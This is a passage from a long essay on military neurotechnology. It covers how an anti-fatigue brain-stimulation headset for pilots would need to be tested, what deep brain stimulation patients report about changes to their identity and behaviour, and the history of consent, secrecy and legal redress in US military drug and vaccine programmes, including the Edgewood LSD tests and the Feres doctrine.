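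4. Somebody has to look for costs to abilities that the device is not meant to improve. The US Army has begun to do this: Duffy, Feltman and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations associated with transcranial direct current stimulation for enhancement*, ran a double-blind, sham-controlled experiment on active-duty soldiers that also checked for unwanted effects on mood, sleepiness and thinking. Basu's three patients show why the check needs to cover closely related abilities too.

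5. Results for individuals matter as much as the average. If half the pilots improve and a quarter get worse, the average may look good while the device endangers some crews. Expertise may matter as well. In one study that van der Groen and colleagues cite, tDCS made novices' musical improvisation more creative but harmed that of experts, and military pilots are experts. The same person can also respond differently on different days, so one good session should not qualify someone for the headset.

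6. The later stages of testing need realistic conditions, such as lost sleep, heat, dehydration, noise and a demanding mission. Some of this is possible in a simulator. The trial should also compare the headset with what a commander could do instead, including a nap, caffeine or a second pilot taking over.

7. Repeated use needs its own study, lasting months and with dozens of sessions per person. It should track skin injuries, sleep, mood and brain function, and continue after people leave the programme. Short trials cannot show whether the effect fades, whether pilots come to need more stimulation or whether they start taking risks because they trust the device.

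8. Testers must also find out what happens when the stimulation stops, since batteries fail and a pilot may need to switch the headset off in flight. In Basu's study, reaction times quickly slowed again after stimulation ended, and the last unstimulated block was slower than the first. The patients may simply have been tired by then. But if stimulation leaves people worse off when it ends, a pilot could lose the benefit and pay the cost during the landing.

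## What patients with brain implants report

Laboratory experiments last only hours or days, so the best evidence about living with a device that keeps changing the brain comes from patients. By 2013, more than 100,000 people had received deep brain stimulation (DBS), in which surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain and connect them to a pulse generator under the skin. Most of these stimulators are open-loop, meaning they run at a steady setting, but some now adjust themselves.

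### An implant that adjusts itself

In Parkinson's disease, cells in the subthalamic nucleus and the nearby globus pallidus often produce a strong beta rhythm, roughly 13 to 30 cycles per second, when movement is slow and stiff. The rhythm weakens when medication or stimulation takes effect. Medtronic makes an implant that senses this rhythm and adjusts the current accordingly. The US Food and Drug Administration approved this adaptive mode in February 2025.

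*Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways the implant can respond. In single-threshold mode, it raises the current to its upper limit within a quarter of a second when the rhythm exceeds a set level, and drops it to its lower limit just as fast when the rhythm subsides. In dual-threshold mode, it raises the current over two and a half minutes when the rhythm is too strong, lowers it over five minutes when the rhythm is weak, and otherwise holds it steady.

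A clinician sets the thresholds and the upper and lower current limits for each patient. In an earlier study the current could fall to zero, and symptoms sometimes came back, so the lower limit now has to be high enough to control them. Although the stimulation is called adaptive, its algorithm is locked. The current changes all day, but the rule for changing it stays the same until a clinician reprograms it.

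Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues (2025) tested both modes in the ADAPT-PD trial, described in *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease*. They enrolled 68 patients already stable on continuous stimulation. Eleven had no brain signal that met the trial's standard, mostly because of interference, and others withdrew or could not tolerate the adaptive settings. The remaining 45 tried at least one mode at home, and 30 of them tried both.

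The patients kept diaries of their good hours, when their symptoms were under control and they had no troublesome involuntary movements. The goal was for at least half of them to lose no more than two good hours a day compared with continuous stimulation. In dual-threshold mode 91% of patients stayed within that limit, and in single-threshold mode 79% did. But the team chose the limit after the fact, and it is generous, since a patient who lost an hour and a half of good time every day would count as a success.

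*Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) reports that patients in dual-threshold mode gained an average of about 1.4 good hours a day. However, while 22 of them did better than on continuous stimulation, 13 did worse. In single-threshold mode, 13 did better and 16 did worse. All but one of the side effects from stimulation cleared up while clinicians were still adjusting the settings, and nobody had a serious problem with the device during the ten-month follow-up. But patients who went back to continuous stimulation left the trial, so the follow-up covers only people who got on well with adaptive stimulation.

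Medtronic's press release, *Groundbreaking study published in the Journal of the American Medical Association* (2025), lists patient preference among the trial's successes. But Koeglsperger and colleagues report that about 45% of patients preferred adaptive stimulation even though they had fewer good hours with it. These patients may have valued something the diaries missed, such as steadier symptoms. People can evidently like a device that does worse on the measure its designers set out to improve. The diaries and the preferences both came from patients, so two kinds of self-report can disagree.

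Other trials are much smaller. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Busch, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025), six of eight patients chose to stay on the adaptive mode, but the patients knew which mode they were using. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Oehrn and colleagues, 2024) was a blinded trial with four men. Adaptive stimulation, with a faster rhythm as the signal, reduced the time they spent with bothersome symptoms. *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease* (June 2026) studied walking in five participants.

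Even the beta rhythm, which researchers have studied for years, accounts for only about 17% to 20% of the differences in movement symptoms between patients. Its links with mood and cognition are weak and inconsistent. Heartbeats and body movements can contaminate the recording and trigger stimulation at the wrong time. A fatigue headset would depend on a signal with much less evidence behind it.

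### Feeling estranged and feeling restored

Movement diaries don't record how patients feel about themselves. Researchers have interviewed patients about this, but most were on continuous stimulation, so their answers are only indirect evidence about closed-loop stimulation.

In one trial, an epilepsy implant learned each patient's brain activity and warned of likely seizures, without stimulating the brain. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six volunteers from the 15 people who received it. Four felt more confident or more in control, and one of them said of the device, "it became me". A fifth ignored the warnings. The sixth had never really thought of herself as epileptic, and the constant beeping and red light made her feel sick all the time. She became depressed, as she had been before.

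Although this implant only gave advice, it changed how two of the six patients saw themselves. A headset that repeatedly warned a pilot that she was unfit to fly could also affect her confidence, particularly if most of its alarms were false.

Gilbert and colleagues also refer to a study in which one of them interviewed 17 people from three Australian states who had DBS for Parkinson's disease. Eight (47%) reported feeling estranged from themselves at least occasionally. The researchers saw a strong link with how patients had felt about their illness: all eight had felt alienated by it, while the four who had not felt that it intruded on their lives reported no estrangement. The other five gave unclear answers. With so few patients, the link is only suggestive. If the eight cases had fallen at random among the 17 patients, there would still have been a 5% chance that none of those four would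 be affected.

Estrangement was not always unpleasant. More patients described feeling restored, sometimes so much that they overestimated their abilities. One woman felt 15 years younger, tried to move a pool table, ruptured a disc and spent two months in a wheelchair. Such overconfidence may be more dangerous in a pilot than feeling odd, because the pilot would have no reason to report it.

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) gave a more positive account. De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2017), in *Becoming more oneself?*, interviewed 18 patients chosen to cover a wide range of experiences. Therapists had recommended some of these patients for their special experiences or their ability to describe what they had experienced. After DBS, 13 felt more like themselves, four felt unchanged and one felt less like herself. Some of the 13 also found particular changes alien, for instance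 in libido or assertiveness.

The Australian researchers counted occasional episodes of estrangement, whereas de Haan's figures are overall judgements, and neither group chose a representative sample. Their results therefore do not show that estrangement is eight or nine times as common in Parkinson's disease. The review *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology* found negative effects on users in 16 of 36 publications, but this does not give a rate among patients. Some patients are untroubled. In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, one man cheerfully called himself a cyborg and was surprised when his doctor insisted that he was a person.

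Most of the OCD patients felt more like themselves after treatment, but they were comparing it with years of compulsions. Their reports offer little reassurance to a healthy pilot, who has no illness to recover from, so any change to the pilot's personality would be a change away from their normal self.

### Where the "electric doll" comes from

Kamieński supports his warning about lost agency by mentioning patients with deep brain stimulation (DBS) who felt "like a machine" or an "electric doll". Both remarks appear in *Me, Myself and My Brain Implant* (Kraemer, 2011), a philosopher's study of how patients experience DBS, which quotes the second as "like an electronic doll". Kraemer took them from *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease* (Schüpbach et al., 2006). Two of the 29 patients in that study made the remarks, one each.

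The stimulators ran continuously, without an algorithm to adjust them, so the patient's remark about a doll is not evidence that closed-loop stimulation makes people feel like puppets. Schüpbach's team thought the feeling might come from difficulty accepting the implanted hardware, and they were surprised that more patients did not have it.

The patient who felt like a machine was a 38-year-old journalist. Her movement improved by 75%, but she lost her passion for her work and her interest in her family. Before the operation, she had said that fighting the disease gave her life meaning. Twelve of the 29 patients lost a similar driving force. The stimulation itself or a reduction in medication can also cause apathy, so there is no way to know which of these caused hers.

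Schüpbach and colleagues also recorded marital conflict in 17 of 24 couples, and only nine of the 16 patients who had jobs before surgery went back to work. The patients moved better and reported a better quality of life, yet their relationships and work did not improve. A military trial that measured only alertness in the cockpit would miss problems like these.

### Changes that other people noticed first

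Patients do not always notice changes in their own mood and impulsivity. De Haan and colleagues describe a study of 40 people with Parkinson's disease who had become more impulsive and less persistent three months after surgery. Relatives said the patients acted more on the spur of the moment, but the patients did not report this change.

One of de Haan's interviewees, whom she calls Adrian, became far more open within minutes of the stimulator being switched on, but realised it only when someone asked whether he had noticed. He was delighted and believed he had become his natural self. His wife was glad that his OCD had eased, but felt that he was no longer the man she had married.

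Feeling good can be a side effect. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* covers 18 OCD patients, seven of whom had short periods of hypomania, a state of unusually high energy and spirits. These periods followed changes to the settings and lasted about two days. Most of the patients enjoyed them and wished they would last longer. In a more severe case, one of the 17 Australians developed mania and attempted suicide. Her children told her they no longer recognised her because she had become so impulsive.

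*Mental Side Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Movement Disorders* (Cyron, 2016) traces reports of mental side effects to 1995 and notes that large studies from experienced centres tend to find milder ones. The cause is often hard to identify because surgery, disease progression and medication changes can all alter behaviour. For example, about 17% of Parkinson's patients on one common class of drugs develop compulsive habits such as gambling or shopping.

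Patients sometimes recognise that stimulation has changed their behaviour. One Australian woman set off on foot towards her husband, a journey that would have taken days. She knew she was not herself and that the cause was her stimulator, which clinicians had turned up that day. A closed-loop device would remove that clue, because it adjusts the current many times a day without an appointment.

Relatives can be wrong too. Adrian had had OCD since he was 13, so his wife may never have known him without it. Another man in Schüpbach's study wanted more independence once he could move again, while his wife preferred him "nice and docile". People around a pilot also have their own interests. A commander might welcome a bolder pilot and see no problem to report.

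### When the maker or the trial disappears

Patients with implants depend on someone to repair and adjust them. Second Sight, a Californian company, made the Argus II, which stimulated the retina to give blind people crude vision from a camera mounted on glasses. More than 350 people received the company's implants. It stopped making the Argus II in 2019 to concentrate on a brain implant, then ran short of money and laid off most of its staff in 2020. The magazine IEEE Spectrum reported in 2022 that users could no longer count on repairs or replacement parts, and that one man who needed an MRI scan could not get advice from the company.

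The epilepsy trial also ended badly for at least one participant. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* describes Leggett, a woman who had had epilepsy since birth and received the implant at 49. When NeuroVista, the company that developed it, ran out of money, she had to have the device removed, although she wanted to keep it. Someone who feels that a device has become part of her can suffer a loss when it is removed, even if the surgery goes without complications.

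A soldier could face either problem after leaving the service. An armed force that offers an implant should decide before the operation who will maintain, reprogram or remove it after discharge, and set aside money that will still be available if the manufacturer goes out of business. Civilian doctors will also need the technical documents, even if the device was classified.

A headset is simpler because the pilot can hand it back, but its effects might continue afterward. DBS may change the connections between brain cells in ways that outlast the stimulation, and nobody has established whether hundreds of sessions of stimulation through the scalp could do something similar. Munyon (2018), in *Neuroethics of Non-primary Brain Computer Interface*, suggests that devices that speed up reactions or help identify threats might also change how soldiers respond emotionally to killing, including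 killing civilians by accident. He thinks the later effects on mental health are hard to predict and wants active monitoring from the start. This uncertainty is another reason to keep checking pilots after they leave the air force.

### What carries over to a healthy pilot

Unlike the patients' implants, the pilots' headset needs no surgery, its current does not act on deep structures as DBS does, and the wearer can take it off, so the mania and impulsivity described above may never occur. But avoiding surgery does not rule out all psychological effects. The review of clinical neurotechnology mentions paralysed people who became more anxious while using non-invasive BCIs to spell out words.

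Patients also agree to an implant because they hope for relief, and that hope affects what they report. In one trial of DBS for severe depression that de Haan and colleagues cite, three of 15 patients improved with real stimulation and two of 14 with sham stimulation. A pilot who wants to keep flying may have a similar reason to say the headset suits her. DBS patients have specialists who know them and can change the settings, whereas a deployed pilot might have only a flight surgeon with no training in brain stimulation.

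These reports show that stimulation can affect the judgement a wearer would use to assess herself, so safeguards cannot rely only on her noticing a change. The reports do not give a rate of harm for the headset. A better system would test her mood, impulsivity and risk-taking before first use, then repeat the tests on a fixed schedule whether or not she feels different.

Someone should also question the people around the pilot, separately from her. Researchers already do this with DBS patients. In *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, a psychologist interviewed patients and caregivers separately so that each could speak freely, starting before surgery. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* describes a similar Australian study in which patients and caregivers seemed to have little idea beforehand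 that personality might change. For the pilot, this would mean briefing a crewmate and, if she agrees, a family member on what to look for. They should report to a clinician outside her chain of command who has the authority to take the headset out of use even if she disagrees.

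## Consent and redress in the armed forces

An independent clinician can take a headset away from a pilot only if the pilot's commanders allow it. Armed forces have given soldiers drugs and vaccines for decades, and that record gives some idea of whether commanders would allow it. None of the cases below involved brain stimulation, but the pilot, like the soldiers in them, would depend on the military for information about the risks and might find it hard to refuse or to get compensation.

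### LSD and the Edgewood volunteers

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) began MKUltra, a secret research programme on controlling behaviour, in 1953 with the approval of its director, Allen Dulles. Its officers and contractors gave LSD, a hallucinogenic drug, to people who had not agreed to take it. Nobody knows how many, because the agency destroyed most of the files in 1973. The Army scientist Frank Olson fell to his death from a New York hotel window nine days after CIA officers put LSD in his drink. Congress paid his family $750,000, but no official went on trial. Jared Genser of the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of brain data, told Marine Corps Times that neurotechnology must not become the next MKUltra.

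The US Army's experiments are a closer parallel, because the Army had rules on consent and described its subjects as volunteers. The Defense Department's *Edgewood Arsenal Chemical Agent Exposure Studies* (Health.mil, 2015) reports about 7,000 subjects between 1955 and 1975, while a news report republished by the veterans' group Swords to Plowshares gives about 7,800. Researchers at the arsenal, in Maryland, exposed many of them to nerve agents, antidotes, hallucinogens, irritants or blistering agents, and gave others only placebos or performance tests. The National Research Council counted 741 soldiers in the LSD tests. Edgewood staff also gave LSD to groups of soldiers at Fort Bragg in 1958 and Fort Benning in 1960 to see whether it would disrupt a unit. According to Health.mil's *Cold War*, everyone involved was a volunteer.

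Soldiers who volunteered for military research could be used in experiments they had not agreed to. Justice Scalia (1987) recounts in *United States et al. v. Stanley* that Master Sergeant James Stanley volunteered in February 1958 for what he thought was a test of protective clothing. Researchers secretly gave him LSD four times that month. According to his legal complaint, he later suffered hallucinations and memory loss, and sometimes woke at night and beat his wife and children without remembering it afterwards. His marriage ended in 1970. He learned about the LSD only in December 1975, when the Army wrote to ask him to join a follow-up study of "volunteers who participated".

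The Army had already adopted rules that should have prevented this. The Institute of Medicine's *Veterans at Risk* (1993) summarises an investigation by the Army's Inspector General. In June 1953 the Army adopted a modified version of the Nuremberg Code, the principles that judges set out after trying Nazi doctors, which make voluntary consent essential. Every project was supposed to go to the Secretary of the Army for approval. But the rules did not define which experiments counted, and researchers found several ways round them:

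- In 1953 they did not submit Operation TOP HAT, in which Chemical Corps personnel tested ways to clean off mustard gas, nerve gas and biological agents. The Army treated it as a local field exercise in the line of duty. The men had not volunteered and did not know what they were taking part in.
- They sought approval for whole classes of drugs rather than for a particular drug at a particular dose.
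- In 1957 they began testing stronger nerve agents without a new review, on the grounds that this merely extended projects approved years before.

In 1959 Army Secretary Wilber Brucker gave blanket approval to projects using "non-lethal incapacitating agents". Research on volunteers continued until 1975, when Acting Secretary Norman Augustine suspended it after protests from Congress, the press and the public.

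A headset programme could use the same loopholes. An air force might approve "non-invasive stimulation" as a class, call the first flights training, and treat a software update that doubles the current as an extension of approved work. An adaptive algorithm could change the stimulation without anyone filing an update. Approval should therefore name the device, the software version and the operating limits, and should lapse when any of them changes.

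Secrecy also protected the people who ran the tests. Army intelligence staff noted in a 1959 study that anyone claiming compensation would have to prove that LSD had caused the injury, and that good security could hide the Army's use of the drug. Justice William Brennan quotes the study in his dissent from Scalia's opinion. According to the Swords to Plowshares report, officials later acknowledged that they had not given all participants full information about the chemicals.

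The health effects are still uncertain. The Defense Department's account cites a three-volume study from the 1980s that found no significant long-term harm among the Edgewood volunteers. However, the National Research Council noted that its evaluations did not cover the effects of LSD, so the finding does not apply to people who, like Stanley, were given the drug.

Former subjects won a court case over information and medical care four decades after the last tests, too late for many of them. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the Army must give them newly acquired information that may affect their well-being, according to Justia's summary of *Vietnam Veterans of America v. CIA* (2015). The court also found a duty to provide medical care. The Ninth Circuit's amended opinion, *Vietnam Veterans of America v. CIA* (2016), kept both duties and rejected the argument that the Army could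 leave the care to the Department of Veterans Affairs.

### Tablets and injections under orders

Before the 1991 Gulf War, US commanders feared that Iraq would use soman, a nerve agent. Pyridostigmine bromide, a drug that doctors had long prescribed for a muscle disease, can make the antidotes to soman work better if soldiers take it before an attack. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved the drug for this purpose, so the military would normally have needed each soldier's consent. In December 1990 the FDA issued a rule that let it waive consent when getting consent was "not feasible" in combat, and it granted the Defense Department a waiver for the drug. An appeals court upheld the rule the following year.

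About 250,000 US troops took the drug, and many had stomach trouble or an urgent need to urinate. The FDA had expected the military to give them written information about it, but most never received any. Units also kept few records of who had taken how many tablets, so later researchers studying veterans' chronic illnesses had to rely largely on the veterans' memories. A federal advisory committee concluded in 2008 that the drug was one cause of Gulf War illness, while the Institute of Medicine considered the evidence insufficient. Better records might have settled the question. Nobody was punished, but Congress responded in 1998 by reserving such waivers for the president.

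The anthrax vaccine had a stronger scientific case. The government licensed it in 1970, and an expert committee judged it acceptably safe and effective in 2002. In 1997, Defense Secretary William Cohen announced compulsory vaccination for all US forces. More than a million people had received the vaccine by 2004. Several hundred refused, and commanders disciplined, discharged or court-martialled many of them.

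Six anonymous plaintiffs argued that the anthrax vaccine's licence did not cover inhaled anthrax, the threat the military had in mind. If they were right, the vaccine was experimental for that purpose, and the military needed either consent or a presidential waiver. In December 2003 a federal judge, Emmet Sullivan, agreed and stopped compulsory vaccination. Eight days later the FDA declared the vaccine effective against inhaled anthrax. Sullivan blocked the programme again in October 2004 because the agency had not given the public a proper chance to comment. The military then made the vaccine voluntary, and about half the troops offered it declined. The FDA repeated its decision after taking comments, compulsory vaccination resumed, and the courts upheld the FDA.

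Half the force lost trust in a vaccine that had reasonable evidence behind it. The dispute also left people with punishments for refusing an order that a judge later found the military had no right to give. An air force that wants to require a headset should settle the headset's legal status before ordering anyone to wear it.

Amphetamines are the nearest precedent for the pilot's headset, because pilots took them to fight fatigue. *Neuroscience, Ethics, and National Security* (Tennison and Moreno, 2012) cites a report for the US Army that found amphetamines and modafinil about equally good at reducing the mental effects of fatigue on long missions. The Air Force issued Dexedrine, an amphetamine, as a "go pill". On the night of 17 April 2002, two F-16 pilots who had taken it, Majors Harry Schmidt and William Umbach, saw gunfire from Canadian soldiers training at Tarnak Farm, near Kandahar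 in Afghanistan. Schmidt believed he was under attack. A controller told him to hold fire, but he dropped a laser-guided bomb that killed four of the Canadians and injured eight.

The pilots' lawyers argued that the drug might have impaired their judgement, and the Air Force blamed the pilots. It first charged them with offences including involuntary manslaughter, then dropped those charges. In 2004 a general found Schmidt guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and docked about $5,700 of his pay. Umbach received a reprimand and retired. Nobody established whether the pills contributed, and the pilots might have done worse without them.

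The pills were officially voluntary, and pilots signed a consent form stating that they could decline. But the form added that the commander could find a pilot unfit to fly that mission for declining a pill when its use seemed advisable. Because flying is a large part of a pilot's standing and career, this condition put pressure on every pilot to sign.

### Why injured soldiers can rarely sue

If a careless federal employee injures a civilian in the United States, the civilian can usually sue the government under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. The Act excludes claims arising from combat in wartime. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court added a much broader exception, now called the Feres doctrine. It bars service members from recovering damages under the Act for injuries "incident to service", meaning those connected with their military duties.

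The Court has since given three reasons for barring these lawsuits. The relationship between the government and its soldiers is distinctively federal, injured soldiers already receive disability and death benefits, and lawsuits would draw judges into sensitive military matters and damage discipline. The benefits are valuable because veterans can claim them without proving negligence, but paying them does not establish who made a mistake or give anyone much reason to avoid another. Britain's experience also weakens the argument about discipline. It had a similar bar until 1987, when Parliament lifted it for later injuries, and its forces have not become noticeably less disciplined.

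Stanley first sued the government for negligence, but the lower courts rejected the claim under the Feres doctrine. He then sued individual officials for violating his constitutional rights, arguing that they may have been civilians and were not necessarily his superiors, so his claim did not threaten the chain of command. The Supreme Court ruled against him five to four. Scalia accepted that some of the officials might not have been Stanley's superiors, but held that the injury was still incident to service. He reasoned that even finding out whether a case affected discipline could force officers to testify about their commands. He admitted that where to draw the line was "essentially a policy judgment".

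Brennan replied that the ruling gave officials absolute immunity from damages even when they intentionally violated soldiers' rights. Courts could still order the military to stop an illegal experiment, as the majority agreed, but that did not help people already injured. This explains much of the difference between Stanley's case and the anthrax case. The vaccine's opponents knew what the military wanted to inject and asked a judge to stop it. Stanley could not have done so, because he did not learn for 17 years that he had been given LSD. A pilot who does not know when her headset stimulates her, or what it can do, would be closer to Stanley's position.

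Stanley eventually received some money. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon OKs Paying Ex-GI Given LSD* reported that the Defense Department had dropped its opposition to compensating him. Congress' *For the relief of James B. Stanley* (1994), a bill passed for him alone, directed the Treasury to pay him $400,577. Few injured soldiers could expect Congress to pass a law on their behalf. The Los Angeles Times' *Soldier Given LSD in ’58 Settles Suit for $400,000* reported that arbitrators awarded Stanley the same sum in 1996, in a split decision, 38 years after the experiment.

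### The claims system and the law in 2026

Since 2020, service members have been able to file medical malpractice claims with the military. Congress created this system in a 2019 law named after Richard Stayskal, a soldier who believes that military doctors missed several chances to diagnose his lung cancer. *Medical Malpractice Claims* (2026), a report to Congress by the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), explains that the law covers malpractice by the department's own health care providers in its medical facilities. Lawyers from the service that provided the treatment decide the claim. A claimant who loses can usually appeal to a board within the department, but not to a court.

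In the year to September 2024 the services completed 80 claims and offered settlements in 12. They rejected 25 on the merits and 27 because the claimant had not corrected an incomplete filing, for instance by supplying an expert's report. Another 11 were filed late. The remaining five came from third parties or involved care outside a covered facility.

More recent figures are no better. *The military has approved less than 10% of medical malpractice claims* (Nieberg, 2026) reports 764 claims since 2020, of which the services had approved 73 and denied 398 by May. The percentage in the title includes claims still under review, and about 15% of decided claims succeeded. The services had paid about $15 million of the $400 million that Congress set aside for ten years. Stayskal's own claim failed. Lauren Palladini, a soldier who lost her fertility after an Army doctor's error, won hers after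 about six years, but the military reduced her economic damages because of her other benefits. She told Nieberg that most of her disability pay was for unrelated injuries.

The redress system would probably be of little use to a pilot harmed by a neurotechnology headset. If an engineer set the current too high, or the algorithm misread her brain signals in flight, the system probably wouldn't cover her claim because the mistake wasn't made by a doctor in a military hospital. If a flight surgeon fitted the device carelessly in a clinic, she would still need an expert to show that it caused her symptoms. An outside expert could hardly do that without the software and the logs, which might be classified.

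The courts are unlikely to help injured service members soon. In November 2025 the Supreme Court refused to hear the case of Cameron Beck, an Air Force sergeant killed while riding his motorcycle home for lunch. A government employee distracted by her phone had turned in front of him. Justice Sotomayor (2025), in *Beck v. United States*, called the Feres doctrine difficult to justify but thought that Congress should change it. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, noting that lower courts disagree about off-duty crashes, recreational accidents and sexual assault. In an earlier dissent he wrote that the Court had never given a coherent justification for the doctrine. The disagreement among lower courts would do little to help a pilot hurt by a headset on a mission, since her injury would plainly be incident to service.

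The doctrine was still in force in August 2026, when the Pacific Legal Foundation, a campaigning law firm, argued for overturning it (Scacchi and Levine, 2026, *Policymaking from the bench has harmed servicemembers for more than 75 years*). In June, members of both parties had proposed another exception, for sexual assault, modelled on the malpractice law (Kime, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would let service members sue US military for sexual assault*). A law professor was still urging Congress to act in late November (Mohamed, 2026, *Congress, you can declare that sexual assault has no place*). An exception for sexual assault would not cover experimental devices.

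Suing the manufacturer may be more promising. In April 2026 the Supreme Court let Winston Hencely, a former soldier, continue his suit against the military contractor Fluor over a suicide bombing by a Fluor worker at a US base in Afghanistan. The 6–3 ruling rejected a broad "battlefield preemption" theory (Nitzberg 2026, *Supreme Court liberals side with Clarence Thomas on Taliban suicide bomber lawsuit*). The federal tort law does not block Hencely's claims under state law (Lyskawa 2026, *High Court Revives Military Vet's Injury Claims*). But equipment makers have a separate defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter co-pilot who drowned after a crash because he could not get out. A manufacturer can escape liability for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company disclosed the dangers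 it knew about. If the Air Force approved the headset's operating limits in detail, the pilot might be unable to sue either the Air Force or the company.

### What officers think about refusing

The best survey of military opinion on these questions is *Neuroenhancements in the Military* (Sattler, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022), which studied mid-ranking officers, most of them British, at Britain's Joint Services Command and Staff College. The researchers held three workshops, of 8, 24 and 10 people, then invited 1,353 officers and a few civil servants to complete an online survey and analysed 332 responses. Participants rated 16 statements about pills, brain implants and brain-controlled artificial limbs on a seven-point scale. The table gives some of the results, leaving out milder and neutral answers.

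| Statement | Clearly agreed | Clearly disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| The military should supply enhancement pills to support mission goals | 30.7% | 17.8% |
| Personnel should be allowed to refuse an order to take them | 74.1% | not given |
| Personnel should decide freely whether to join research on pills | 91.0% | not given |
| Personnel should decide freely whether to join research on implants | 88.8% | not given |
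| Before surgery, personnel should know whether they can keep an implant after service | 96.1% | none |
| An enhancing implant remains military property | 23.9% | 26.5% |

Three-quarters of these officers clearly supported a right to refuse pills, even though they might one day have to order others to take them. Support was lower among those who had deployed more often and those who most wanted the military to supply the pills. The researchers suggest that repeated deployment may make people think more hierarchically. Age could also explain it, but they did not collect ages, to keep the survey anonymous. Either way, a pilot's immediate commander may be less sympathetic to a refusal than the average officer in the survey.

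In the workshops, officers considered remotely manipulating a soldier's thinking or senses a serious breach of dignity. They also wanted soldiers to know which comrades had received an enhancement, so that they could predict how each person would behave. But nobody mentioned holding superiors accountable for bullying subordinates into accepting one. The officers may have thought such bullying unlikely, or, because they give orders themselves, they may not readily see orders as pressure.

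The survey's sample was small and far from representative. Only 28% of those invited started the survey, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. The survey left out enlisted soldiers, who have less power to refuse. It also asked about pills and implants, so it doesn't show how these officers would regard a closed-loop headset. The anthrax programme provides evidence of what troops did rather than what officers said, and it too suggests that many would refuse if they could.

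### Should a pilot be able to say no?

James Giordano, who has also called for a right to opt out without penalty, wants consent to continue during and after service. He told Marine Corps Times that personnel should receive updates on any adverse effects and know whether they could get continuing care if something went wrong.

In *Can a Soldier Say No to an Enhancing Intervention?*, Latheef and Henschke (2020) argue that a soldier may sometimes have to accept an enhancement. A soldier who prefers a familiar weapon, they reason, ought to give it up for one that is just as effective against the enemy and much less likely to kill civilians. Similarly, a soldier who makes decisions about killing ought to accept a device that reliably improves those decisions. They also argue that people who enlist agree to follow orders and risk their lives, which weakens their claim to refuse something much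 less dangerous.

Latheef and Henschke attach strict conditions to compulsory use. The device must be non-invasive and temporary, and it must be more than merely likely to improve moral decisions. Side effects count against compulsion. The argument for compulsion is also weaker for conscripts and for people who enlisted because they were poor and had few other choices. Even when all the conditions hold, Latheef and Henschke call for safeguards, which they do not specify.

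The analogy with weapons is useful but limited, because a soldier can notice that a weapon is bad and put it down, which is harder with a device that affects her judgement. The pilot's headset would also fail to meet the conditions. The experiments described earlier found that scalp stimulation did not reliably improve vigilance, let alone moral decisions, and hardly any looked for long-term harm. On present evidence, an order to wear the headset would be unjustified even by the standards of people who think such orders can be legitimate.

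Pyridostigmine is probably the strongest case for compulsion in this history, since commanders feared an imminent attack and the drug might have saved lives. Tennison and Moreno note that US military law already requires soldiers to accept medical treatment that makes them fit for duty, and that the government has tended to defer to commanders in combat over unproven treatments. Soldiers might someday have to accept a proven headset under the same rule. But even under time pressure, the military could have told troops what they were taking and recorded who took it. It should have to do both even when it does not need soldiers' consent.

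Giordano's standard has difficulties too. Stanley volunteered, but his consent did not protect him because the Army lied about the experiment. Consent protects people only if they get honest information, preferably from someone who does not work for the programme. Consent also cannot be literally continuous, because a pilot who is falling asleep cannot properly reconsider. In practice, she could decide again before each flight.

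"Without penalty" is hard to define, as the consent form for go pills shows. A commander should not send an exhausted pilot on a mission just because she has declined the headset. Grounding her is a safety decision, but it can still feel like a punishment, and it becomes one if she loses flight pay or a promotion. A fair rule would be to treat her exactly like any other pilot who is too tired to fly. The decision to ground a pilot should not rest on the headset's fatigue reading, since most of its alarms could be false.

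Pressure from comrades is harder to regulate. Latheef and Henschke describe how military training builds loyalty to the unit, so a soldier who refuses may feel she is letting the others down, and she may be right if someone else has to fly her mission. The openness that the British officers wanted would increase this pressure, because everyone who knew which pilots used the headset would also know which had refused. The crew on a flight arguably needs to know, but the rest of the squadron and the promotion board do not. Spare crews would also help, since a refusal burdens comrades less when someone rested is available.

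Researchers disagree about how far all this undermines consent. Latheef and Henschke consider soldiers a vulnerable group, with some similarities to prisoners. Moreno, Gross and colleagues (2022) reject this view in *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation*. They accept that rank and peer pressure can distort a decision, but argue that soldiers can weigh risks and should be free to accept them. Even so, they support keeping superiors away from recruitment and having an independent monitor oversee it, which would also address much of Latheef and Henschke's concern about pressure.

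Moreno and colleagues add that volunteers need to know the military purpose as well as the medical risk. A healthy pilot gets little or no medical benefit from an enhancement, so the case for taking part depends on whether the device is militarily necessary, meaning that nothing cheaper or safer would do the same job. They criticise a 2019 US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory consent form for a study of anti-fatigue drugs because it stated only that the research would add to knowledge about possible military uses. An honest form for the headset would include a comparison with a nap or a second crew.

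An air force could check whether pilots are really free to refuse the headset by comparing the flying hours, assignments and promotions of those who decline it with those of similar pilots who accept. It should also count how many decline. Half the troops turned down a licensed vaccine when they had the choice, so if no pilot ever declines the headset, the most likely explanation is that they feel unable to.

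Compensation has to be in place before the first flight, because under the Feres doctrine a pilot cannot rely on winning it in court afterwards. Congress could create a fund that pays for injuries from military neurotechnology without requiring proof of negligence, accepts claims for effects that appear years later, and lets claimants appeal to a court. The fund should cover volunteers as well as people acting under orders, because the difference has often been unclear.

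## Rules for medical and consumer neural devices

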